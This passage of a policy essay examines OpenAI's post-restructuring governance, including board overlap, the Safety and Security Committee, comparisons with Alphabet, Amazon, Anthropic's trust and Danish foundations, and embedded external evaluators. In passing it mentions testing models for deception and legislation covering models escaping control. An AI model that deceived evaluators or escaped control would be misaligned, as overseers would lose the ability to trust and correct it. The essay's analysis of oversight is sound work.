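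OpenAI could reply that it wants a mixture. Most directors sit on both boards to keep them coordinated, two stay off the company board to check the rest, and observer seats keep those two informed. That design is coherent, but it means that OpenAI keeps Kolter, the SSC's chair, off the company board to avoid a conflict of interest and accepts some fragmentation as a result. Yet if the SSC's 2025 members remain, three of its five members vote on the company board, and it is hard to see why a vote there would compromise the chair's judgment but not theirs.

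The simplest explanation is probably that the structure was a compromise. The attorneys general secured a chair who had no seat on the company board, while OpenAI wanted the same people on both boards. "Fragmented governance" explains why OpenAI wanted the overlap, but not why the chair was an exception.

### Academics who already vote at Alphabet and Amazon

Academics have full votes on the boards of Alphabet and Amazon, two large companies that develop AI. Alphabet makes the Gemini models, while Amazon makes the Nova models and sells access to many others through its cloud business. The table draws on Alphabet's proxy statement and on Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026).

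| Director | University post | Committees | Director's pay in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Hennessy, Alphabet, since 2004 | Professor of computer science and electrical engineering, Stanford | Governance (chair) | $100,000 in cash and $517,529 in stock |
| Frances Arnold, Alphabet, since 2019 | Professor of chemical engineering, bioengineering and biochemistry, Caltech | Governance | $75,000 in cash and $362,396 in stock |
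| Daniel Huttenlocher, Amazon, since 2016 | Dean of computing, MIT | Security (chair); compensation | $1,095,757 in stock, vesting over three years |
| Andrew Ng, Amazon, since 2024 | Adjunct professor of computer science, Stanford | Nominating and governance | No new award; 3,968 unvested stock units |
| Brad Smith, Amazon, since 2023 | President of Marshall University | Audit | No new award; 2,605 unvested stock units |

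All five stood for re-election in 2026. Equibles, which tracks company filings, lists Hennessy and Arnold as directors in a filing from six days after Alphabet's June meeting. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Proxy Filing summary* records that Amazon's shareholders approved all the company's proposals in May, including the election of its directors.

Ng is the best known of the five in AI, but he isn't an academic director in the sense used here. He founded Google's deep-learning project, Google Brain, and his main job is running AI Fund, which helps entrepreneurs build AI companies. Huttenlocher fits the definition much better. Smith formally meets it, but he spent nineteen years as a senior executive at the software company Intuit, and he brings that experience to Amazon.

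Hennessy has the most power of the five. He has chaired Alphabet's board since 2018 and draws up its agendas. In his 2026 letter to shareholders he wrote that the board was "actively engaged with management" in overseeing responsible AI development. But he and Arnold don't belong to the Risk and Compliance Committee, which Alphabet created in October 2025. The committee oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including those from AI "as needed", and its three members come from finance and business. Hennessy and Arnold can attend its meetings, because Alphabet opens committee meetings to all directors, but they can't vote there, just as Kolter can't vote on the board of OpenAI's company.

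They are also the only two members of the governance committee, which evaluates shareholders' proposals. One proposal in 2026 came from investors led by the Shareholder Association for Research & Education, acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. The investors wanted Alphabet to give its audit committee formal responsibility for AI risks that could affect human rights. They objected that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties the previous October.

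The board recommended voting against the proposal. It argued that the full board already oversaw AI and that its "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" made such a rule unnecessary. It also cited directors who had led world-renowned universities, which describes Hennessy, a former president of Stanford. Alphabet was therefore citing its academics' expertise as a reason not to create a formal duty to apply it. The proxy statement doesn't record what either academic said about the proposal.

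Ng has a more direct role. His committee at Amazon oversees risks from "responsible AI development and AI governance", and it reviewed the company's approach during the past year. Amazon hasn't published what the committee concluded or whether it changed anything. Huttenlocher's security committee, which met twice in 2025, deals with cybersecurity and physical security, which matter for AI safety if someone tries to steal a model.

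The clearest public dispute about Ng's work as a director concerns shareholders' rights. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026) reports that five investor and campaign groups, including Oxfam America, urged Amazon shareholders to vote out Ng and three other directors. The groups accused the four directors of improperly keeping shareholder proposals off the ballot.

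None of these filings shows an academic director delaying a model, winning more money for safety or dissenting on AI. Some may still have done so, since board discussions are private and proxy statements rarely describe disagreements. The comparison with Kolter is also imperfect, because none of the five made a career in AI safety. Alphabet and Amazon show that a working academic can hold a full vote at a company developing AI, but there is no public evidence that the vote has made either company's AI safer.

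### Shareholders' interests and directors' shares

The main objection to giving experts a vote on the company board is that it could weaken the independence that makes them useful. Amazon says its board "represents the shareholders" and exists primarily to build long-term value for them. Alphabet looks for directors who can represent the interests of its shareholders as a whole. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold almost 53 per cent of the votes, so Hennessy and Arnold need their support to stay on the board.

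Being paid in stock also gives academic directors a reason to protect the share price. Alphabet gives Hennessy and Arnold more than four-fifths of their directors' pay in stock and requires each outside director to own at least $1 million of its shares. Hennessy's family trust held 20,624 voting shares in April 2026, worth about $6 million at the price Alphabet used for its stock awards that month. If a safety delay cut the share price by 5 per cent, he would lose about $300,000 on those shares alone, or roughly half a year's pay as a director. Outsiders cannot tell whether a sum like that would sway him, but he would have a personal stake in the decision to delay.

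Amazon pays its directors entirely in stock, and a director who leaves forfeits whatever has not yet vested. The first third of Huttenlocher's 2025 award was due to vest in November 2026. If he had resigned in protest before then, he would have given up the whole award, worth about $1.1 million when Amazon granted it. Threatening to resign is one of the few ways an expert can put pressure on a board without a majority, but Amazon's stock awards make it expensive to carry out the threat.

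Becoming a PBC doesn't by itself remove the objection, as Not For Private Gain warned while OpenAI's restructuring was still under negotiation. The mission-only rule does more to address it, because Kolter would have to vote on safety and security decisions by the same standard on the company board as on the SSC. That considerably weakens the legal argument for keeping him off the company board.

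However, the rule gives the most protection where he already has a vote. Whether a model is too dangerous to release is plainly a safety decision, and the SSC makes it. A vote on the company board would also give him a say over budgets, chips, contracts, executive pay and a share offering, and on most of those the directors may still weigh shareholders' returns. For example, management might propose moving a tenth of the computing power used for safety research to paying customers. Revenue is irrelevant if the board treats this as a safety issue, but if it treats it as ordinary budgeting, the expert must weigh the sales lost by refusing, like every other director.

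OpenAI could narrow that gap by stating that the rule covers money, staff and computing power for safety work, and any executive pay that depends on safety. It would still need to deal with shares separately, because the rule doesn't govern what directors own. Paying the expert only in cash and barring him from owning OpenAI shares would remove the most direct financial interest.

The company board could also have its own safety committee. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article on AI start-ups, discusses making such committees mandatory. An expert on the committee would discuss safety with the directors who approve the budget, but the committee would belong to the company it was meant to restrain. At OpenAI, it would make sense only as an addition to the Safety and Security Committee.

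The simplest change would be for the Foundation to leave Kolter in his current role and appoint a third safety specialist to both boards, which the MOU does not prohibit. That person could vote on the budget and the chief executive's pay, while Kolter stayed out of both decisions. The new director would have one vote in ten on the company board and would face the same conflict as every other director who sits on both boards.

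## The case for two fully separate boards

Some of OpenAI's critics think the main fault in the arrangement is the overlap between the two boards, which a third safety specialist with seats on both would increase. In their view, one or two directors who serve only the Foundation can't make it independent while all the others also help run the company. They want the Foundation to have its own directors, staff and lawyers.

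The coalition Not For Private Gain has made the most detailed case. Its first appeal to the attorneys general, *An Open Letter* (2025), came from nonprofit leaders, former OpenAI employees, and specialists in law, corporate governance and AI. A second coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, includes more than 60 California civic groups, many of them more concerned with what happens to a charity's money than with AI safety.

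Scholars of nonprofit law had raised the problem before either coalition. After the board dismissed Altman and reinstated him in 2023, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, complained that journalists had focused on the wrong actor. They argued that OpenAI was a set of entities built to serve a charity's purpose, so the charity mattered more than its chief executive. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, they warned that the business might subordinate that purpose to profit unless some government authority stayed alert. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, was pleased but wanted details, saying in the interview *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, "The words are great, but what's going to back that up?"

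### The argument and its weakest premise

The critics' reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The Foundation controls OpenAI through its power to choose and remove company directors and through the SSC's say over safety.
2. Those powers restrain the company only if the people who hold them will sometimes act against its commercial interests.
3. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also direct the company and owe it a duty of loyalty.
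4. The Foundation board decides by majority, so the other two can't use its powers alone.
5. The Foundation therefore can't be relied on to restrain the company.

Hardly anyone disputes the third and fourth steps. The conclusion depends on whether a director on both boards can set the company's interests aside when acting for the Foundation. Not For Private Gain doubted in November 2025 that even "the most informed and conscientious directors acting entirely in good faith" could do this consistently.

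Delaware's courts share some of that doubt. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's information to calculate that paying up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal. Signal offered $21, and the two men didn't share their study with UOP's other directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they owed undivided loyalty to each company and that the law gave them no exemption for serving both. It also suggested that UOP could have had a committee of independent directors negotiate the deal.

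The mission-only rule makes this less of a problem for releases, because it sets one standard for safety decisions on both boards. The conflict is much greater when the Foundation and the company are on opposite sides of a deal, as Signal and UOP were. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain noted that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute as companies, while OpenAI's contribution came from its charity. OpenAI has also proposed that AI developers each give the federal government a 5 per cent stake, without saying whose shares these would be in its own case. If they came from the Foundation, it would lose about a fifth of its holding and the other investors would lose nothing. In both cases, nine people would have to decide what was fair to the charity while also serving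 the company that stood to save money.

Grants create a similar conflict. The Foundation plans to fund technical work on making society resilient to AI, and the most useful research might reveal expensive flaws in OpenAI's models. Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation might avoid such projects and favour courses that teach displaced workers to use ChatGPT.

In a footnote, the coalition argued that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company first, their special voting power mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The *Financial Times* had reported in February 2025, when Elon Musk was trying to buy OpenAI, that the company was considering such powers for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover.

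### What the critics want instead

None of this requires fully separate boards, and Not For Private Gain hasn't asked for them. In 2025 it said that directors might find divided loyalty too hard to manage, and that an important test of the Foundation board would be whether it noticed and acted if that happened. Giving the board a majority of Foundation-only directors would take eight more appointments like Christiano's, or four resignations from the company board.

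The coalition also wants the Foundation to have a chief executive who is independent of the company, which would rule out Altman, and who knows enough to oversee the company's safety decisions. It wants full-time staff and outside experts for the SSC, and it has asked whether the Foundation board has its own lawyers. Separate lawyers would matter in a dispute over how far the Foundation's approval right extends, because lawyers who also represent the company would have a conflict of interest.

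EyesOnOpenAI has pushed for a fuller separation between the nonprofit and the company. Before the restructuring, it wanted OpenAI's charitable assets moved to an independent nonprofit, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Its precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. After the restructuring went ahead, EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a new review of whether the Foundation's governance protects them. It pointed to text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as grounds for asking whether Microsoft had picked the board, though the messages are not enough to settle that question.

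The Blue Cross model protects the charity's money, but a foundation that only holds an insurer's stock has no special authority over how the insurer behaves. OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024 would have separated the nonprofit from the company in much the same way, leaving the nonprofit with money and its own staff but no control. For people concerned mainly with AI safety, separate boards are worth having only if the Foundation also keeps its power over the company. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, stated the aim more narrowly, telling CalMatters he hoped for "a truly independent body" in place of one that "feels any pull toward profits".

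### The September 2026 compliance review

Not For Private Gain's review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements rated each of the company's 20 commitments to the attorneys general.

| Rating | Commitments | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant (5) | Headquarters in California; Foundation control through Class N shares; unchanged mission; published Charter; SSC's power to halt releases | OpenAI's public statements and filings; Kolter's testimony that the SSC had twice formally requested delays |
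| Presumed compliant (8) | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets held in California; Foundation approval of major changes; SSC's status and approval right; the chair's observer seat; meetings with the states; advance notice of changes; training for overlapping directors | No public sign of a breach |
| Partially compliant (1) | Reducing risks to teenagers and others | New protections, but also lawsuits and criticism from child-safety experts |
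| Potentially noncompliant (3) | Mission-only rule; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors on the company board | The Hugging Face hack; no known oversight staff; directors' business ties to OpenAI |
| Uncertain (1) | Independent board committees and conflict-of-interest policies | No public confirmation that the committees exist |
| To be determined (2) | A second Foundation-only director; the annual public report | Deadlines still ahead |

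For eight commitments, the coalition had seen nothing wrong but had little or no direct evidence that OpenAI was keeping them. This is probably its most revealing finding. The SSC's approval right is one of the eight, because the contract that creates it is private.

The three "potentially noncompliant" ratings are suspicions, and some have better evidence than others. The hack gives reason to doubt that OpenAI put safety first, but it doesn't show that directors considered profits, which the rule forbids. Staff can make a bad decision about testing without considering the share price. The evidence on resources is stronger. The company must provide the people and money the Foundation reasonably needs, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone dedicated to overseeing the company.

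All the SSC's members are part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and most of those it announced were hired to work on grants. They include Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the Foundation's work on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, who runs its health and science grants. That month OpenAI said the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on science, jobs, resilience and community programmes. By September the Foundation still had no chief executive. The company may be lending the SSC employees, as the MOU allows, but the committee would then rely on people whose managers it is supposed to check.

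The critics' best quotation comes from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it didn't. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain argued that this ignored what OpenAI had promised the states. The question was about research, and the Foundation isn't expected to run a laboratory. But Taylor didn't mention the one committee through which the Foundation is meant to oversee safety, and a chair with no role at the company would be very unlikely to describe the Foundation that way.

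The review also criticised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The framework therefore didn't mention that there were now two organisations, or that the SSC could stop a release the framework would permit. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain described it as weaker than the Preparedness Framework. Under the older policy OpenAI works with outside testers, whereas the newer one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. California can fine the company for breaking the newer one. In August, after the hack, OpenAI said it would update the Preparedness Framework. An SSC with even two or three employees of its own might have caught the outdated passages earlier.

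### The report card

*OpenAI Report Card* appeared around the first anniversary of the MOU, in late October 2026. It names no author, but it quotes EyesOnOpenAI's May letter to Bonta as its own, so that coalition very probably wrote it. The report concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements on nonprofit control "but not the intent". It treats Christiano's appointment as a public-relations move during an uproar over safety, and objects that two of eleven directors is still far too few. It also lists deals between OpenAI and businesses in which the company's leaders have a personal stake.

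The report card's verdict on safety is harsher and less careful. Its main charge is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has dismantled safety teams since. But the four closures it counts go back roughly two years. OpenAI dissolved the first of those teams, which worked on controlling superhuman AI, in May 2024, well before the restructuring. The charge about the mission also seems to conflict with Not For Private Gain's finding that the mission hadn't changed. Both can be right, because OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the summary of its mission in a tax filing while its legal purpose stayed the same. The report card is a campaign document, and its facts about the boards are more useful than its grades.

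### The annual mission report

The MOU requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. This improves on Delaware law, which requires a PBC to report only to its shareholders, and only every two years. OpenAI had published no such report by the September review, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. It isn't clear whether one has appeared since.

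Not For Private Gain listed eight topics that the report should cover. Some would settle questions about the SSC that outsiders have been guessing at, such as what counts as a safety decision, when the committee has used its powers, and how OpenAI told it about the incidents that came before the hack. The coalition also asked for figures on the SSC's money and staff that readers could compare from year to year, and for examples of how overlapping directors had handled conflicts. It wanted to know how OpenAI had prepared to keep its Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does.

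Even a frank report would be limited because the company writes it. A separate Foundation with its own staff could publicly report what it had asked for and what the company had refused. The state has also had trouble getting answers. In its November 2026 lawsuit, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

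### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has had something close to full separation since 2023. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects company directors through a special class of shares, Class T. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. None of them sits on the company board, so no one has to switch between the duties of a trustee and those of a director.

The trust could elect one director at first, and Anthropic's charter raised that in stages to a majority as time passed and the company brought in more money. The trust chose Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. The appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, in April 2026 gave directors chosen by the trust a majority of the board.

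Academics are scarce among the trustees. The first five included Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair, and Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 for a government post and now sits on OpenAI's Foundation board. Jason Matheny, also one of the first five, had founded the Georgetown centre where Helen Toner worked, but by then he was head of the RAND Corporation. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined in 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined in January 2026, comes closest to being an academic. He taught law at Stanford for many years before serving on California's Supreme Court, and was running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace when the trust appointed him. None of them worked mainly for a university when they became trustees.

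The trust's best-known weakness is that shareholders can rewrite it. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but what it called failsafe provisions let a large enough supermajority of shareholders alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust had any real power while Anthropic kept the thresholds and other terms private. OpenAI's arrangement is better protected, since neither side can end the MOU without the other's consent and a state can go to court over it. By contrast, only Anthropic, or shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, can enforce the trust.

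The trust also has no counterpart to the SSC, so its trustees can elect a director who cares about safety but can't halt a release. And separation hasn't brought specialists onto the company board. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan are experienced executives, but none of them made a career in AI safety. OpenAI has appointed two specialists, though their colleagues can outvote them. Anthropic's independent trustees can choose most of the company's board, and so far they have chosen mainly business leaders.

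### What separation might cost

OpenAI's worry about "fragmented governance" covers several possible problems. A Foundation board with no company directors might learn about a dangerous project late. The two boards might deadlock over a model while engineers and customers wait. Or they might gradually lose contact, until the Foundation's directors no longer understood the business well enough to judge it.

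Information is the easiest of these to deal with. The Foundation would keep its access rights under the MOU and could still send observers to the company's board. Staff who could follow up between meetings would probably help more than another overlapping director.

A stand-off is harder to rule out. On paper the Foundation would win, because it can replace the company's directors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two leaders of EyesOnOpenAI, argue that this should worry investors, since the Foundation could sell every ordinary share it owns and still control the board. They expect the tension between returns and mission to end in a legal reckoning that ordinary investors will pay for. Overlap suppresses that conflict by putting the same people on both boards, so a properly independent Foundation would make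 OpenAI's shares riskier to own. The critics accept that risk as necessary for a Foundation that acts on its stated mission.

Denmark has decades of experience with foundation-controlled companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about three-quarters of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk but owns little more than a quarter of its shares. In May 2025, as the company lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs and announced that its chief executive would leave, the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, joined the company's board as an observer. In October the foundation and the board disagreed over how many directors to replace. The company's chair and six other directors announced they would leave, and in November the foundation used its votes to elect Sørensen chair of the company as well.

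The two boards did come to disagree, and the foundation responded by bringing them back together. The episode shows how much a foundation can do when its board isn't full of the company's directors. Sørensen went from observer to chair in six months, but Kolter has no such prospect while company directors hold nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven votes. However, the dispute at Novo Nordisk was about commercial performance, and nobody knows whether a foundation would act as forcefully to make a company slow down.

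Research on other Danish foundations gives some support to separation. The law professor Henry Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen studied 113 companies that foundations owned between 2003 and 2008. They measured "managerial distance", which partly reflected how separate the foundation's leadership was from the company's. Companies with more distance tended to perform better financially. This correlation doesn't prove that separation caused the better results, and profit is the wrong measure for a safety committee. But the finding is evidence against the claim that a foundation must share directors with a company to control it competently.

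The closest Danish parallel to Kolter's position is at the brewer Carlsberg. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the votes at the company, has long had a board of professors elected by the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters. Flemming Besenbacher, a nanoscientist at Aarhus University, chaired both the foundation and the brewer for about a decade. When he stepped down, the two jobs went to different people.

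## The case that no board seat is enough

Even a fully separate Foundation would choose its own directors, and it could keep their discussions secret. Some critics, including two former OpenAI board members, therefore want outsiders to inspect the company's work and a government to have the power to stop it.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, were among the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. In an essay for *The Economist*, *AI Firms Mustn’t Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI’s Board* (2024), they wrote that they had joined hoping OpenAI's structure could be a model for responsible AI development. They argued that if any company could have governed itself safely, it was OpenAI, where a nonprofit board with a mandate to protect the mission was in charge. They concluded from their experience that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure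 of profit incentives", and called on governments to regulate. In a TED talk that year, according to OODA Loop, Toner said she wanted outside auditors to examine AI companies' work so that the companies "aren't just grading their own homework".

The argument applies even to strong, honest directors. Toner and McCauley's board had full legal authority over OpenAI and used it to remove Altman, but he was back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. One episode can't prove that self-governance always fails, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, speaking for the board that replaced theirs, rejected Toner and McCauley's account. The essay also came out before the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general. California can now go to court to enforce the SSC's powers, so Kolter's seat isn't quite the self-governance that Toner and McCauley had in mind, though OpenAI's own board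 still decides who fills it.

Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal whose research helped make modern AI possible. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he asked researchers at the leading developers to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be "pushing humanity towards the brink". He argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He thinks shareholders, profits and fear of rivals constrain even chief executives who say they want to slow down.

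Bengio was writing to employees, so his letter doesn't apply directly to Kolter, who doesn't work for OpenAI and whose committee can refuse a release. Bengio also conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He was also recruiting, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. He only partly agrees with people who rely on government, because he doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time.

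Christiano accepted a board seat a month before Bengio's letter, yet he agrees with part of this view. He wants the public to judge every AI developer by what outsiders can verify, and by that standard his own board seat is no evidence that OpenAI is safe. He also wrote that reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level would take national and international coordination, which no company's directors can provide.

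### Credibility without power

A harsher version of the argument is that a respected professor can weaken oversight by making it look stronger than it is. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who served on the European Union's expert group on AI, popularised the term "ethics washing" for this in 2019. He accused industry of cultivating ethical debates to distract the public and delay regulation.

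Suppose the SSC allows a release by three votes to two, with Kolter and Christiano against. OpenAI can truthfully announce that its independent safety committee reviewed the model. Many people will assume that the committee's two specialists were satisfied, and because its proceedings are confidential, neither can easily correct them. The two could resign, but they may not be free to explain why, and if they stay they lend their reputations to a decision they opposed.

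"Without power" is too strong for Kolter's position, though, since he has testified that his committee has twice requested delays. The phrase fits advisory boards much better.

### Google's ethics council and other advisory boards

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Five of its eight members were academics, including the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath. The council was due to meet four times that year.

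One of the academics, the Carnegie Mellon privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. More than 2,000 Google employees petitioned to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

The episode shows how little protects an advisory board from the company that created it. But the council collapsed in a dispute over its membership before it could give Google any advice, so we can't infer from it whether academics would have stopped a harmful product.

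Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is a better test because its AI ethics board lasted for several years. In 2019 Axon took the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras. In 2022 a majority of the board advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine members resigned, among them the New York University law professor Barry Friedman, and Axon paused the project. The board's advice had failed, but by resigning publicly the members stopped Axon from benefiting from their reputations.

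In October 2025, OpenAI set up an advisory board, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, with several university researchers among its eight members. OpenAI said at the time that it remained responsible for its decisions.

These advisory boards all had less power than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so a seat on the SSC shouldn't be judged by their poor record. Google's council had no right of approval, no contract entitling it to information and no recourse to a court. OpenAI can't abolish the SSC in nine days, as Google did with its council, without breaking an agreement with California. A tougher test is to compare a board member with outsiders who have staff, time and access to the company's systems.

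### Outside assessors at Anthropic

Until 2026, outside testers usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face hack, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a company that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wanted evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

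Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to this in September 2026, comparing the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The following month, Anthropic brought in six people from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access to their models.

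Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to work as an evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better.

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove confidential details. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it had to leave out. Readers can't check the reasoning, but they know roughly what is missing, which is more than anyone outside OpenAI knows about the SSC's decisions.

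Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to Anthropic, and any authority it has there lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, and explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety. His experience should make METR better at its job, but he will be scrutinising an industry that employs many of his former colleagues.

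Gyges's objection to the banking comparison is hard to answer. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. But Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November the company named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. It gave them narrower access than he had promised.

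Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside the company, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce says this access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. It covers computing costs but pays no fee. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which might well include the most dangerous ones.

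Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rule that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance can approach the assessors, but they must involve the company before any substantive discussion, which is likely to discourage those with something awkward to report.

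Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Goodfire is a doubtful case. It studies the internal workings of AI models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. The main audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't much of an outside check.

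*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which is far more than a six-week pilot provides.

### Government evaluators

Many advocates want assessments that companies can't refuse. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Encode, asked for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by government. The White House has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire their own outside safety auditors.

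None of the three main proposals in Congress is law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two of them, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they were used internally or released. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve, which the SSC has no clear power to do.

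A law's details matter as much as its existence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft bill that Anthropic wrote and circulated. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. But the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The SSC can halt a release without meeting any such threshold. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill's limits might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

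The table compares Kolter's seat with two of the current assessments and the SAFE draft.

| | Kolter's SSC seat | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Government evaluators (SAFE draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints?** | Foundation board | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff | The government |
| **Who pays?** | Carnegie Mellon for his main job; OpenAI for any director's fee | METR's own funds | Transluce's own funds; OpenAI covers computing costs | Presumably taxpayers |
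| **What may they see?** | Company board papers; models, research and staff within reason | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | A handful of models and selected tests and records | Models before internal use or release |
| **What may they publish?** | Very little, because proceedings are confidential | Conclusions, with redactions | Findings on released models, with redactions | Probably limited by trade-secret law |
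| **What may they stop?** | A release, if the committee agrees | Nothing | Nothing | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |

### Who can refuse a release today

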